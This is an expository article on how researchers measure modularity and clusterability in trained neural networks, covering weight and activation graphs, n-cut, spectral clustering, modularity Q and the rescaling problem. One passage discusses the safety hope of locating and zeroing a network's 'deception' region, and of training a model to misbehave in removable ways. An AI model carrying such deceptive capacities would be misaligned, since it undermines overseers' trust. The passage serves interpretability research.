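# Measuring modularity and clusterability in neural network connectivity

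## What it means for a trained network to split into parts

Modularity in a neural network is the degree to which the network divides into parts that work largely on their own. An artificial neural network consists of many simple units connected by adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, and the usual procedure is not designed to produce separate parts. To find out whether parts form anyway, researchers treat the trained network as a graph, with units as points and connections as lines, and look for groups of units that are tightly connected to each other and loosely connected to other groups. It is harder to determine whether these groups also do separate jobs.

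### Neurons, layers and weights

Each unit is a neuron, a name borrowed from the brain. It takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay put once training ends. In the notation of Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, neuron $j$ in layer $d+1$ has the activation

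$$o_j^{d+1} = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \omega_{ij}^{d}\, o_i^{d} + \theta_j^{d}\Big),$$

where $\omega_{ij}^{d}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ in the layer before, $\theta_j^{d}$ is the bias, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1.

The multilayer perceptron is the simplest design. It has an input layer, some hidden layers and an output layer, and every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer and to none in its own. A typical example in this literature classifies images of 28 by 28 pixels and has four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs, one per class, for a total of about 400,000 weights. Convolutional networks, which are common for images, instead slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. The activations from one filter at every position form a map called a channel, which shows where in the image some pattern occurs.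 Since all positions share the same weights, studies of modularity usually count a whole channel as one neuron.

Training runs the network on examples, measures its error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Several common additions affect the final weights. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so that no neuron can rely on a few particular others. L1 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights close to zero. L2 regularization penalizes the weights' squares, so it affects large weights most. Pruning sets small weights to exactly zero, usually a few at a time late in training. Pruning 90% of the weights in the perceptron above leaves about 40,000 connections.

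Looking at the weights will not reveal a network's parts, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, leaves the network's computation unchanged. Members of one group may therefore sit anywhere in the table of weights, and finding them takes an algorithm. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating network weights as a kind of data that generative models can produce, describes networks as decomposing into reusable sub-circuits but warns that the boundaries of these modules are not local in the raw parameters.

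### Separate wiring and separate jobs

Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections fall within groups of neurons rather than between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which groups of neurons carry out distinct sub-tasks. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes the two because the groups that carry out distinct sub-tasks may not be the groups defined by the network's connections.

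A network with separate wiring but no division of labor is easy to build. One can train a classifier of handwritten digits, make an exact copy, and average the two networks' outputs. The wiring splits cleanly in half because no connection runs between the copies before the final step, but both halves do the same job.

Large weights can also connect two groups of neurons when one has no effect on the other, though the example is slightly more contrived. Suppose group A handles the left side of an image and group B the right. Two neurons in A always have equal activations, and both feed the same neuron in B, one with a weight of +3 and the other −3. Their contributions cancel on every input, so B behaves as if A were absent. A graph built from the sizes of the weights still shows a heavy link between the groups. *Introduction*, a post from a project at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, cites this kind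 of cancellation as a reason to doubt that the weight of the connections between two subnetworks measures how much they communicate.

Trained networks show milder versions of both mismatches. Béna and Goodman built a small network from two groups of 25 neurons and gave each group its own digit to read. The task required the groups to exchange roughly one bit, namely whether the two digits had the same parity. The groups specialized only weakly in their own digits, even with only about one in nine of the possible connections between them in place, which counts as very modular on the usual score.

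Image classifiers provide evidence that parts of a network can take on distinct jobs without planned separation. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier manual investigation by Cammarata and colleagues, who found small subnetworks with recognizable sub-tasks, including one that detects cars using neurons that detect parts of cars. Nobody had trained that network to keep sub-tasks apart. This evidence is weaker than the two-digit experiment, though, because a network that allows every connection may still give most of them tiny weights, so the car-detecting neurons could turn out to be fairly separate after all.

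The groups found in a network's wiring sometimes match the separate functions it performs. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) describes a network trained on synthetic data from three independent networks placed side by side. An algorithm grouped the trained network's neurons, and each group was connected only to the inputs and outputs of one of the three. This was an especially easy case because the three problems had nothing in common, so connections between them could not help solve any of them. Recognizing objects in photographs does not divide so cleanly into separate problems.

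Full functional modularity is a demanding standard. In the idealized network that Hod and colleagues describe, the overall task needs every sub-task, only one group of neurons implements each sub-task, and each group implements nothing else. Real networks can at best approach this, and checking how close they come means running them, because a map of the connections shows neither what the neurons respond to nor what the network can no longer do without them. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brains, as Béna and Goodman note, and have two main tools. They record which areas respond to what, or they study what a person or animal can no longer do after an injury. Researchers can use both methods on the same artificial network, as often as they like. In place of studying an injury, they lesion the network by switching off a chosen group of neurons and measure how much performance drops.

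### Why anyone measures it

The main motive for looking for parts is interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. Nobody can make sense of 400,000 weights by reading them, but if the network consists of weakly interacting parts, an analyst can study them one at a time and then combine the findings. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) makes this case and adds that a definition based only on the learned weights needs no data, so the answer cannot depend on which inputs a tester tried. Hod and colleagues have the more modest aim of using a program to screen a large network for groups of neurons that deserve a closer look, since manual investigation of the car-detector kind is slow.

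Some people who work on AI safety hope to use modularity to remove dangerous behavior from a network. They reason by analogy with the brain, where neuroscientists have tied language and memory consolidation to particular regions without fully understanding how those regions work. If large networks also develop regions with distinct roles, and researchers can identify them from the pattern of connections, a safety team could find the region behind deception, for example, and set its weights to zero. This seems much easier than reading a network's individual thoughts. It would also damage other abilities, but further training might restore them without rebuilding the removed region. An openly speculative variant would deliberately train a model to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehavior collects in a module that engineers can remove.

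This assumes that groups of neurons identified from their connections also perform distinct functions, and there are reasons to be wary of that assumption. The analogy with the brain is loose because long connections take more material and energy in a brain than short ones, which may favor compact local groups, whereas a standard artificial layer has no penalty for distance. Some artificial neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so removing a group to disable one function may disable others too.

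A more basic worry is that neural networks are not weighted graphs. *Introduction* notes that anyone who wants to use a graph measure therefore has to choose a procedure for converting the network into a graph. The project's members found none of the available procedures uniquely justified. They would have preferred to measure the information that parts exchange, but the obvious candidate, mutual information, is also flawed. It measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another, so it is very high for two parts that never communicate if the activations of each are enough to reconstruct the same input approximately.

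The 2020 paper acknowledges that it offers "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'". It also warns that a technique that reveals a little about a network could give false assurance that a system is safe if people believe it reveals a lot. This warning applies most strongly to the plan of cutting out a dangerous module, because an engineer who removes the wrong group may conclude that the danger is gone.

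### From pixels and friendships to neurons

Methods for dividing a graph into groups are older than their use on trained networks. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, mention one early motive from computing, which was to spread tasks over parallel processors while keeping the traffic between them low. In that problem the number of processors determines the number of groups, but in a neural network nobody knows the number or size of the groups beforehand.

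Later studies of neural networks adopted the normalized cut, or n-cut, a score from computer vision. *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* (Shi and Malik, 2000) introduced it to divide photographs into meaningful regions. Shi and Malik made each pixel a node and linked nearby pixels by edges, with heavier edges between pixels of similar brightness. Splitting such a graph by cutting the edges with the least total weight tends to slice off stray pixels, because a lone pixel has few edges. Shi and Malik therefore measured the cut as a share of each group's total connections. Cutting off a lone pixel then scores badly because it severs all of that pixel's connections.

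This method's results are harder to interpret for neurons than for pixels. Shi and Malik chose edge weights to reflect how likely two pixels are to belong to the same object, and anyone can compare the resulting regions with the photograph. The weight between two neurons reflects how strongly one drives the other, which doesn't establish that they serve the same function, and there is no equivalent of the photograph for checking the clusters.

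Network science came to the problem through social and biological networks, where the groups are called communities. Girvan and Newman (2002), in *Community structure in social and biological networks*, repeatedly removed the edge that lay on the largest number of shortest paths between nodes. If only a few edges join two communities, all paths between them run through those edges, so they are removed first and the communities separate. The modularity score Q, which compares the edges inside groups with the number expected by chance, grew out of the same line of work. The 2002 paper closes with suggestions for further use, including "functional clusters within neural networks". Calling these clusters functional presumes that they have distinct functions, which later researchers would have to test.

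Watanabe and colleagues were early to apply community detection to trained layered networks. Ordinary methods are designed for communities whose members connect mostly to each other, but neurons in the same layer do not connect to each other at all. Watanabe and colleagues therefore grouped neurons within a layer when those neurons had similar connections to the layers on either side.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* returned to the more familiar criterion of strong connections within groups and weak ones between them, and let groups span layers. It applied the n-cut to small perceptrons trained on small images, and found that pruned networks often split more cleanly than copies of themselves with shuffled weights. According to a footnote, the paper uses "modular" and "clusterable" more or less interchangeably. The title therefore overstates the result, because a module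 in ordinary English has a particular function, and the measurements only showed how strongly the groups were connected internally relative to their connections with each other.

Two papers from 2021 replaced it, one on wiring and the other, by Hod and colleagues, on what the groups do. In the first, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) called their quantity a graph-theoretic analog to modularity, extended the measurements to convolutional networks, and concluded only with the "hope" that clusterable networks are also in some sense modular. Below, a partition is any division of all the neurons into non-overlapping groups, and a cluster is one group in a partition that an algorithm produced, whether or not the group has its own function. "Clusterable" describes wiring only. Specialization is a group's tendency to serve one sub-task more than others, and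 it needs separate evidence.

Recent papers still differ in how much of that evidence they collect. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) computes Q for recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, and notes that high modularity in neural systems often goes with functionally specialized subnetworks. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) instead measures what individual neurons do. Its network had to decide which of two noisy signals was stronger, and the analysis sorted neurons by the signal they favored before examining their connections. Neurons mostly excited others that favored the same signal and mostly inhibited those that favored the other one. The connections in that network therefore matched the neurons' functions, but much of the pattern was in the signs of the weights, which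 the n-cut studies of 2020 and 2021 discard.

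## Turning a trained network into a graph

Filan and colleagues build their graph from the trained weights alone. In a perceptron, every neuron becomes a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Two neurons share an edge if they sit in adjacent layers, and the weight of the edge is the absolute value of the network's own weight, so connections of +0.7 and −0.7 both become edges of 0.7. With the neurons numbered from 1 to $N$, a square table called the adjacency matrix holds the whole graph:

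$$A_{ij} = A_{ji} = \begin{cases} |w_{ij}| & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in adjacent layers,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the perceptron with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, $N$ is 784 + 1,024 + 10 = 1,818. Each of the roughly 400,000 connections appears in the table twice, once for each neuron it joins.

Pruning sometimes removes all of a neuron's connections. Filan and colleagues drop such neurons because the clustering algorithm divides by each neuron's total edge weight, which is zero for them. A neuron that has lost only its outgoing weights stays in the graph, although it can no longer affect the output.

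Neurons in the same layer never share an edge here, so they can be clustered together only through their connections to neurons in other layers. Watanabe and colleagues instead group the neurons of a single layer by the similarity of their connections. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) does the same but counts only incoming connections.

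### Convolutions, batch normalization and skip connections

In a convolutional network, the nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers. Filan and colleagues leave out the input and the fully connected layers at the end. One channel feeds another through a small grid of weights, a slice of the filter, and the weight of the edge between them is the slice's L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values. A 3 by 3 slice with 0.1 in every cell has an edge weight of 0.9, as does one with 0.9 in one cell and zeros elsewhere. The L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, would give 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Filan and colleagues also tried the L2 norm and found similar results.

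Many convolutional networks also apply batch normalization between layers. This step shifts each channel's values to a standard mean, divides them by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and multiplies them by a learned factor $\gamma$. After training, $\sigma$ is a stored running average, so the step amounts to a fixed multiplication that the raw weights do not show. Hod and colleagues correct for it by multiplying the weights by

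$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A weight of 0.6 counts as about 0.2 if $\sigma$ is 3 and $\gamma$ is 1. The stored $\sigma$ comes from activations on the training images, so a trace of the data does enter this graph, though building it requires no new inputs.

Skip connections are harder to represent in a graph. They carry a layer's output past one or more layers and add it back later, as in ResNet image classifiers. When a unit feeds several layers, Hod and colleagues treat it as several separate neurons, so copies of one channel can fall into different clusters.

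Other ways to represent skip connections come mostly from research on metanetworks, which are networks that take the weights of other networks as input. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023) adds edges without parameters for the skips. *Meta Pruning via Graph Metanetworks* (2025) gives each such edge the value 1 when the skip adds its input unchanged, and links a channel only to its counterpart in the later layer. A clustering study that adopted this rule would probably find more clusters running through many layers, since an edge of 1 is large compared with most trained weights.

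### Graphs built from activity

Hod and colleagues also build a graph in which each edge measures how strongly two neurons' activations are correlated. They run the network on a validation set and, for each neuron, rank the inputs by how strongly they activate it. The edge weight is the square of the Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between the two neurons' rankings. Ranks are suitable here because networks are nonlinear, so the relationship between two neurons' activations may not be linear.

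Hod and colleagues use the activations from just before the ReLU, the function most of these networks apply to each neuron's sum. ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. They expect the negative values to carry information too, since a strongly negative sum may mean that the feature a neuron detects is clearly absent. For a channel, they first take the L1 norm of its whole activation map.

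Any two neurons can have an edge in this graph, whether or not they are in adjacent layers. The perceptron's 1,024 hidden neurons form 523,776 pairs, but only 196,608 weights connect them. An edge therefore no longer implies a connection. Two neurons that receive input from the same patch of an image will correlate even if neither influences the other. Hod and colleagues still found no clear difference between the two graphs when they tested what the clusters do.

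Correlation is only one way to use activity. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared eight measures of similarity between neurons in the same layer. Some were "upstream", such as whether two neurons vary together across inputs or react to the same small changes in the input. Others were "downstream", such as whether changes in two neurons move the outputs in similar ways. In 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits, measures within each family largely agreed about which neurons belong together, but the two families agreed little with each other. Untrained networks showed the same split, and training narrowed it only slightly. Neurons that respond alike may therefore not have similar effects, so choosing how to define edges also means choosing whether "function" refers to a neuron's responses or its effects.

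### What the graph leaves out

Spectral clustering, the algorithm used in these studies, needs an undirected graph without negative edges, so the weight graph discards the sign and direction of every connection. It also omits biases and activations. A graph can retain this information. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) uses directed edges that keep their weights and nodes that keep their biases. The original network can be recovered from this graph, but not from the one used for clustering.

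Two hidden neurons, P and Q, can have opposite effects but look identical in the graph. If both have no bias and a weight of 0.8 from the same pixel, both have an activation of 0.8 when the pixel has brightness 1. If P connects to the output for "seven" with a weight of +1.5 and Q with a weight of −1.5, P adds 1.2 to the evidence for a seven and Q subtracts 1.2. The graph ignores the signs of the weights, so each neuron has an edge of 0.8 to the pixel and an edge of 1.5 to the output, and no algorithm could use the graph to distinguish them. The correlation graph also loses the sign because it squares correlations, so +0.9 and −0.9 both become 0.81.

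This may not matter if the aim is to find neurons that bear on the same question, since P and Q both help determine whether the image is a seven. It matters more if the sub-tasks consist of opposing influences, such as two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, because strong inhibition between the groups looks exactly like strong cooperation.

Removing the direction of edges also makes different arrangements look the same. If nodes P and Q each share an edge with R, then P and Q may both feed into R, or P may feed into R and R into Q. These cases could be distinguished by the nodes' layers, but the clustering algorithm does not use them.

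A graph built only from the weights leaves out the biases, so it can't show that a neuron is dead. For example, a ReLU neuron with two incoming weights of 1, inputs that never exceed 1, and a bias of −3 always has an activation of zero, because its sum never rises above −1. The graph still includes its edges at full weight. The graph also leaves out the data, so a weight of 5 from a pixel that is black in every image becomes a heavy edge even though it transmits nothing.

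### The rescaling problem

A more serious difficulty is that the same function can have many different weight graphs. For any positive number $c$, ReLU$(cz) = c\,$ReLU$(z)$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ therefore multiplies its activation by $c$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ cancels the change. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this for any neuron in a fully connected ReLU network.

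For example, suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 0.5 and 1, a bias of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of 3. On inputs of 1 and 2, its sum is 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 2, and it passes on 2 × 3 = 6. Doubling the incoming weights and the bias makes the sum 1 + 4 − 1 = 4, and with the outgoing weight halved, the neuron still passes on 4 × 1.5 = 6. Inputs that made the sum negative still do, so the activation is zero in both versions. The bias has to double too, because leaving it at −0.5 would make the neuron pass on 4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75.

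The effect on the scores can be large, as in a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$. Input $x_1$ feeds $h_1$, which feeds both outputs, while $x_2$ feeds $h_2$, which feeds only $y_2$. All five weights are 1 and the biases are zero. One group contains the neurons numbered 1 and the other contains those numbered 2, so only the edge from $h_1$ to $y_2$ crosses between groups. The n-cut divides the crossing weight by the total edge weight of each group's neurons, here 5 for both groups, and adds the results, giving 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. Rescaling $h_1$ alone gives the following.

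| Factor on $h_1$'s incoming weight | Edge $x_1$–$h_1$ | Edges $h_1$–$y_1$ and $h_1$–$y_2$ | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

All four networks compute the same outputs on every input, but the last looks almost perfectly separable. The best partition can also change. With the factor of 1/2, moving $y_2$ into the first group lowers the n-cut from 0.62 to 0.43, whereas the same move in the original network would raise it.

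Rescaling causes similar problems for other measures computed from weights or activations. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that it undermined attempts to measure how broad a basin a trained network occupies, meaning how far its weights can move before its error rises much. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling neurons independently can put them in any order when they are ranked by activation variance. It proposes multiplying the variance by the sum of the squared outgoing weights, which makes the scaling factors cancel.

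Filan and colleagues ran into the problem when they trained networks to be clusterable by adding a penalty for weights that are hard to partition. Training could reduce such a penalty by rescaling neurons, without making the network more modular in any real sense. They therefore fix each hidden neuron's scale after every training step. If $x$ is the square root of the summed squares of a neuron's incoming weights and bias, the procedure is

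$$\text{incoming weights and bias} \times \frac{\sqrt{2}}{x}, \qquad \text{outgoing weights} \times \frac{x}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The procedure adjusts the hidden layers in order, because each adjustment changes the next layer's incoming weights. The value $\sqrt{2}$ matches a common way of setting a ReLU network's initial weights. In the worked example, $x$ is about 1.22 for the original neuron and 2.45 for the doubled one. Both end up with incoming weights of about 0.58 and 1.15, a bias of −0.58 and an outgoing weight of 2.60, so the two versions have the same graph.

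Filan and colleagues describe this normalization only for the training penalty. For ordinary measurements, they define the graph using the unnormalized absolute weights. Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), which incorporates this work, does the same.

It is hard to judge how much this distorts the published scores. Ordinary training does not optimize for a low n-cut, so there is no reason to expect it to produce scales that lower the score. But training methods can differ in the scales they produce. L2 regularization, for instance, pushes each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights toward equal sums of squares, since that minimizes the total penalty for a given function. Part of a difference in n-cut between networks trained with and without it could therefore come from scale alone. Comparison with shuffled copies does not remove the problem,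 because the shuffling starts from the same arbitrarily scaled weights.

*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling a neuron changes how fast its incoming weights learn relative to its outgoing ones, so a neuron's scale has some meaning during training. This is little help with a finished network. The choice of normalization is also partly a matter of convention, and it affects the score. The six-neuron network scores 0.29 under the $\sqrt{2}$ rule, but about 0.35 under a rule that makes the sum of squares of each hidden neuron's incoming weights equal to that of its outgoing weights.

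The Spearman graph avoids the problem because multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number doesn't change their ranking. The normalized measures that Lange and colleagues tried also avoid it, unlike the raw ones, such as covariance.

### Neurons as nodes

Using any of these graphs assumes that the neuron, or the channel, is the right unit to sort into groups. This assumption fails if the network spreads each feature over many neurons. Suppose a network must pass on two unrelated quantities, $f$ and $g$, both between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron computes $f + g$ and another computes $f - g + 1$. Half their sum, minus 0.5, recovers $f$, and half their difference, plus 0.5, recovers $g$. The two quantities never affect each other's output, but in absolute value every edge into the hidden neurons has weight 1 and every edge out of them has weight 0.5. Splitting this graph into an $f$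 half and a $g$ half, with one hidden neuron in each, gives an n-cut of 1, because half of each group's edge weight leads to the other group. If the nodes were instead the combinations of activations that represent $f$ and $g$, the n-cut would be 0.

Choosing neurons as the graph's nodes is not arbitrary, though, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a layer's neurons can't be mixed freely without changing the network's function. Lange and colleagues expected L2 regularization to have little effect on their modularity scores, because the penalty is unaffected by such mixing while the scores depend on individual neurons. The scores rose, but this only hints that training can align functions with neurons even when the penalty doesn't favor that alignment.

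Filan's thesis points to dictionary learning, which Bricken and colleagues use to describe a network's activations as combinations of a larger set of directions, each meant to correspond to one concept a person can understand. These directions could serve as nodes, but finding them requires data, and the main advantage of the weight graph is that it needs none. Researchers would also still have to define an edge between two directions. Nodes can be coarser too, as in *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), which uses whole attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words.

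## Finding a partition and scoring it

No computer could list every way to divide 1,818 neurons into groups, so researchers need a score for comparing partitions and an algorithm that finds a good partition without trying them all. Studies of trained networks mostly pair the n-cut with spectral clustering, or the modularity score Q with the Louvain algorithm.

### Degree, volume and n-cut

The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, $d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$. The volume of a group $X$ is the sum of its neurons' degrees, $\text{vol}(X) = \sum_{i \in X} d_i$. An edge inside the group adds to the volume twice, once at each end, and an edge that leaves the group adds to it once. If $W(X, \bar X)$ is the total weight of the edges between $X$ and all neurons outside it, the n-cut of a partition into $k$ groups is

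$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Each term is the share of a group's edge weight that leaves it, so the n-cut lies between 0 and $k$.

For example, a network might have three layers of two neurons, $(a_1, a_2)$, $(b_1, b_2)$ and $(c_1, c_2)$, where neurons in adjacent layers share an edge of weight 3 if they have the same number and 1 otherwise. Each neuron has degree 4 in the outer layers and 8 in the middle layer, so if the neurons are grouped by number, each group has volume 4 + 8 + 4 = 16. Four edges of weight 1 cross between the groups, which gives an n-cut of 4/16 + 4/16 = 0.5. If every edge has weight 2 instead, the volumes stay the same, but the crossing weight rises to 8 and the n-cut to 1.

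Filan and colleagues interpret the score more intuitively. If you pick one of the $k$ clusters at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the chance that the edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by $k$. In the six-neuron network, this chance is 0.25 for the split by number, and 0.5 when all weights are equal. Each cluster is equally likely to be picked, so a cluster of two neurons affects the score as much as a cluster of a thousand.

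Scores are comparable only between partitions with the same $k$. The table gives the average n-cuts that Filan and colleagues measured for pruned perceptrons trained on handwritten digits. The last column shows the share of edge weight that would leave a cluster if the edges were unrelated to the partition and all clusters had equal volume.

| Clusters ($k$) | n-cut | Share leaving (n-cut/$k$) | Share leaving by chance |
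|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 4.56 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 7.14 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 8.88 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Even in these networks, when there are seven or more clusters, most of a typical cluster's edge weight connects it to other clusters. This share is exceptionally low for two clusters, probably because of the order of the layers, as explained below.

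### Spectral clustering

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Filan and colleagues use Shi and Malik's approximate method, which has four steps:

1. Place the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$ and compute the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$, and its normalized form, $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}L$.
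2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, and the constant is its eigenvalue.
3. Treat each neuron as a point whose $k$ coordinates are its entries in these eigenvectors.
4. Group the points with the k-means algorithm. It places $k$ centers, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignment settles.

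The method works because of an identity that holds for any list of numbers $f$:

$$f^{\top} L f = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} A_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2.$$

The sum is small when heavy edges join neurons with similar numbers. The eigenvectors with small eigenvalues make this sum as small as possible for their overall size, so strongly connected neurons end up close together and k-means can separate them from the rest. If the graph consists of disconnected pieces, $L_{\text{norm}}$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each piece.

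For the six-neuron network with weights of 3 and 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 has the same value for every neuron, so it doesn't separate them. The eigenvector for 0.5 is +1 on the neurons numbered 1 and −1 on those numbered 2, so k-means recovers the split by number. When all weights are 2, the eigenvalue after 0 is 1, and it occurs four times. Many different eigenvectors then do equally well, so the algorithm's choice of split is arbitrary.

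Spectral clustering is approximate because it solves an easier problem. Von Luxburg (2007) shows in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* that minimizing a two-way n-cut is the same as minimizing $f^{\top} L f$ over suitably scaled vectors $f$ that have one value throughout the first group and another throughout the second. Spectral clustering instead allows the entries of $f$ to be any real numbers. The eigenvector solves this relaxed problem exactly, but k-means then converts its entries back into groups, and the resulting partition may be far from the best.

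Von Luxburg's example of a bad failure is the "cockroach graph", a ladder with the rungs missing from one half. The best even split cuts only two edges, one on each rail, halfway along the ladder. A related version of the algorithm, which uses $L$ without normalizing it, instead separates the two rails by cutting every remaining rung. If 100 rungs remain, it cuts 100 edges instead of two.

The k-means step adds some randomness because its result depends on where the centers start. Filan and colleagues ran it from ten random starts for most networks. They used 100 starts for large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, because the clusters in those networks were less stable.

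### What the eigenvalues say about cuts

The relaxed problem allows every list that a partition could produce, and many others, so its minimum is also a lower bound on the n-cut of any partition. For partitions into $k$ groups, this minimum is the sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues of $L_{\text{norm}}$. In the six-neuron network with $k = 2$, the sum is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The split by number has an n-cut of 0.5, so no other two-way split does better. Published n-cuts would be easier to judge if papers reported this sum beside them, because it limits how much a better algorithm could lower the n-cut.

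The Cheeger inequalities connect eigenvalues and cuts in both directions. Let $\lambda_k$ be the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue. Among all ways to choose $k$ separate groups, take the one whose leakiest group leaks least, and let $\rho(k)$ be the share of edge weight that leaves that leakiest group. For two groups,

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{2} \le \rho(2) \le \sqrt{2\lambda_2}.$$

Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, proved a version for any number of groups,

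$$\frac{\lambda_k}{2} \le \rho(k) \le C k^2 \sqrt{\lambda_k},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the graph. By the left side, a large $\lambda_k$ rules out $k$ well-separated groups. By the right side, a small enough $\lambda_k$ guarantees that they exist. This connection is also the reason that Filan and colleagues could use eigenvalues as a penalty during training.

The guarantee on the right is of little use for networks that are only moderately clusterable. *Approximating Spectral Clustering via Sampling* (2019) derives a bound for the simplest two-way method, which splits the neurons at the best threshold along the second eigenvector. On the scale used here, the resulting n-cut is at most $2\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the lowest possible n-cut. If the lowest possible n-cut is 0.02, the method's partition is guaranteed to score 0.4 or less. If it is 0.5, the bound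 is 2, which is already the maximum for any two-way partition.

With more clusters, the theory covers using the first $k$ eigenvectors but not the whole algorithm. Lee and colleagues replaced k-means with a random geometric partition in their proof and left the analysis of k-means itself open. They also gave some support to the common rule of choosing $k$ by looking for a large gap between consecutive eigenvalues. Filan and colleagues instead fixed $k$ at 12. They repeated some experiments with 2, 4, 7 and 10 clusters and reached similar conclusions for every number except 2.

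### The modularity score and the Louvain algorithm

The modularity score Q compares the edge weight inside clusters with the weight that chance would put there. If $m$ is the total edge weight, then

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)\delta_{ij} = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{w_c}{m} - \left(\frac{\text{vol}(c)}{2m}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if neurons $i$ and $j$ share a cluster and 0 otherwise, and $w_c$ is the weight of the edges inside cluster $c$. The subtracted term comes from a null model, a family of random networks that serves as the baseline. In this one, every edge is cut in half and the loose ends join up at random, so neurons keep their degrees but lose any preference for particular partners.

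In the six-neuron network, the split by number keeps 12 of the 16 units of weight inside the groups, a fraction of 0.75. The fraction expected by chance is $(16/32)^2 + (16/32)^2 = 0.5$, so Q is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. With all weights equal to 2, Q is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Lange and colleagues point out that without the subtraction, the best partition would always be a single cluster containing every neuron.

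When all $k$ clusters have equal volume, Q equals $1 - (\text{n-cut} + 1)/k$, so each score can be computed from the other. The user has to fix $k$ before minimizing n-cut, because n-cut is always at its minimum of zero when $k = 1$. Maximizing Q determines both the number of clusters and their members.

The Louvain algorithm searches for a partition with a high Q. Each neuron starts in its own cluster. The algorithm moves each neuron in turn to whichever neighboring cluster raises Q most, and continues until no move raises Q. It then merges each cluster into a single node, adds up the edges between clusters, and repeats on the smaller graph. In the six-neuron network, joining $a_1$ to $b_1$ at the start raises Q by 0.125, while joining it to $b_2$ leaves Q unchanged, so the first move groups two neurons with the same subscript.

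In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) chose Louvain as the starting point for finding modules in small networks that navigate grid worlds. They consider spectral clustering impractical for large networks because it requires computing eigenvectors and setting the number of clusters in advance. In their tests, Louvain's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges.

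### Small groups, lucky partitions and near-ties

A high Q does not guarantee that the clusters are the right ones. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that maximizing Q can miss small groups even when they are obvious. Their standard example is a ring of cliques, which are sets of nodes that all connect to each other, with a single edge linking each clique to the next. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) recounts that the partition with the highest Q puts several cliques in the same cluster once the ring has enough of them.

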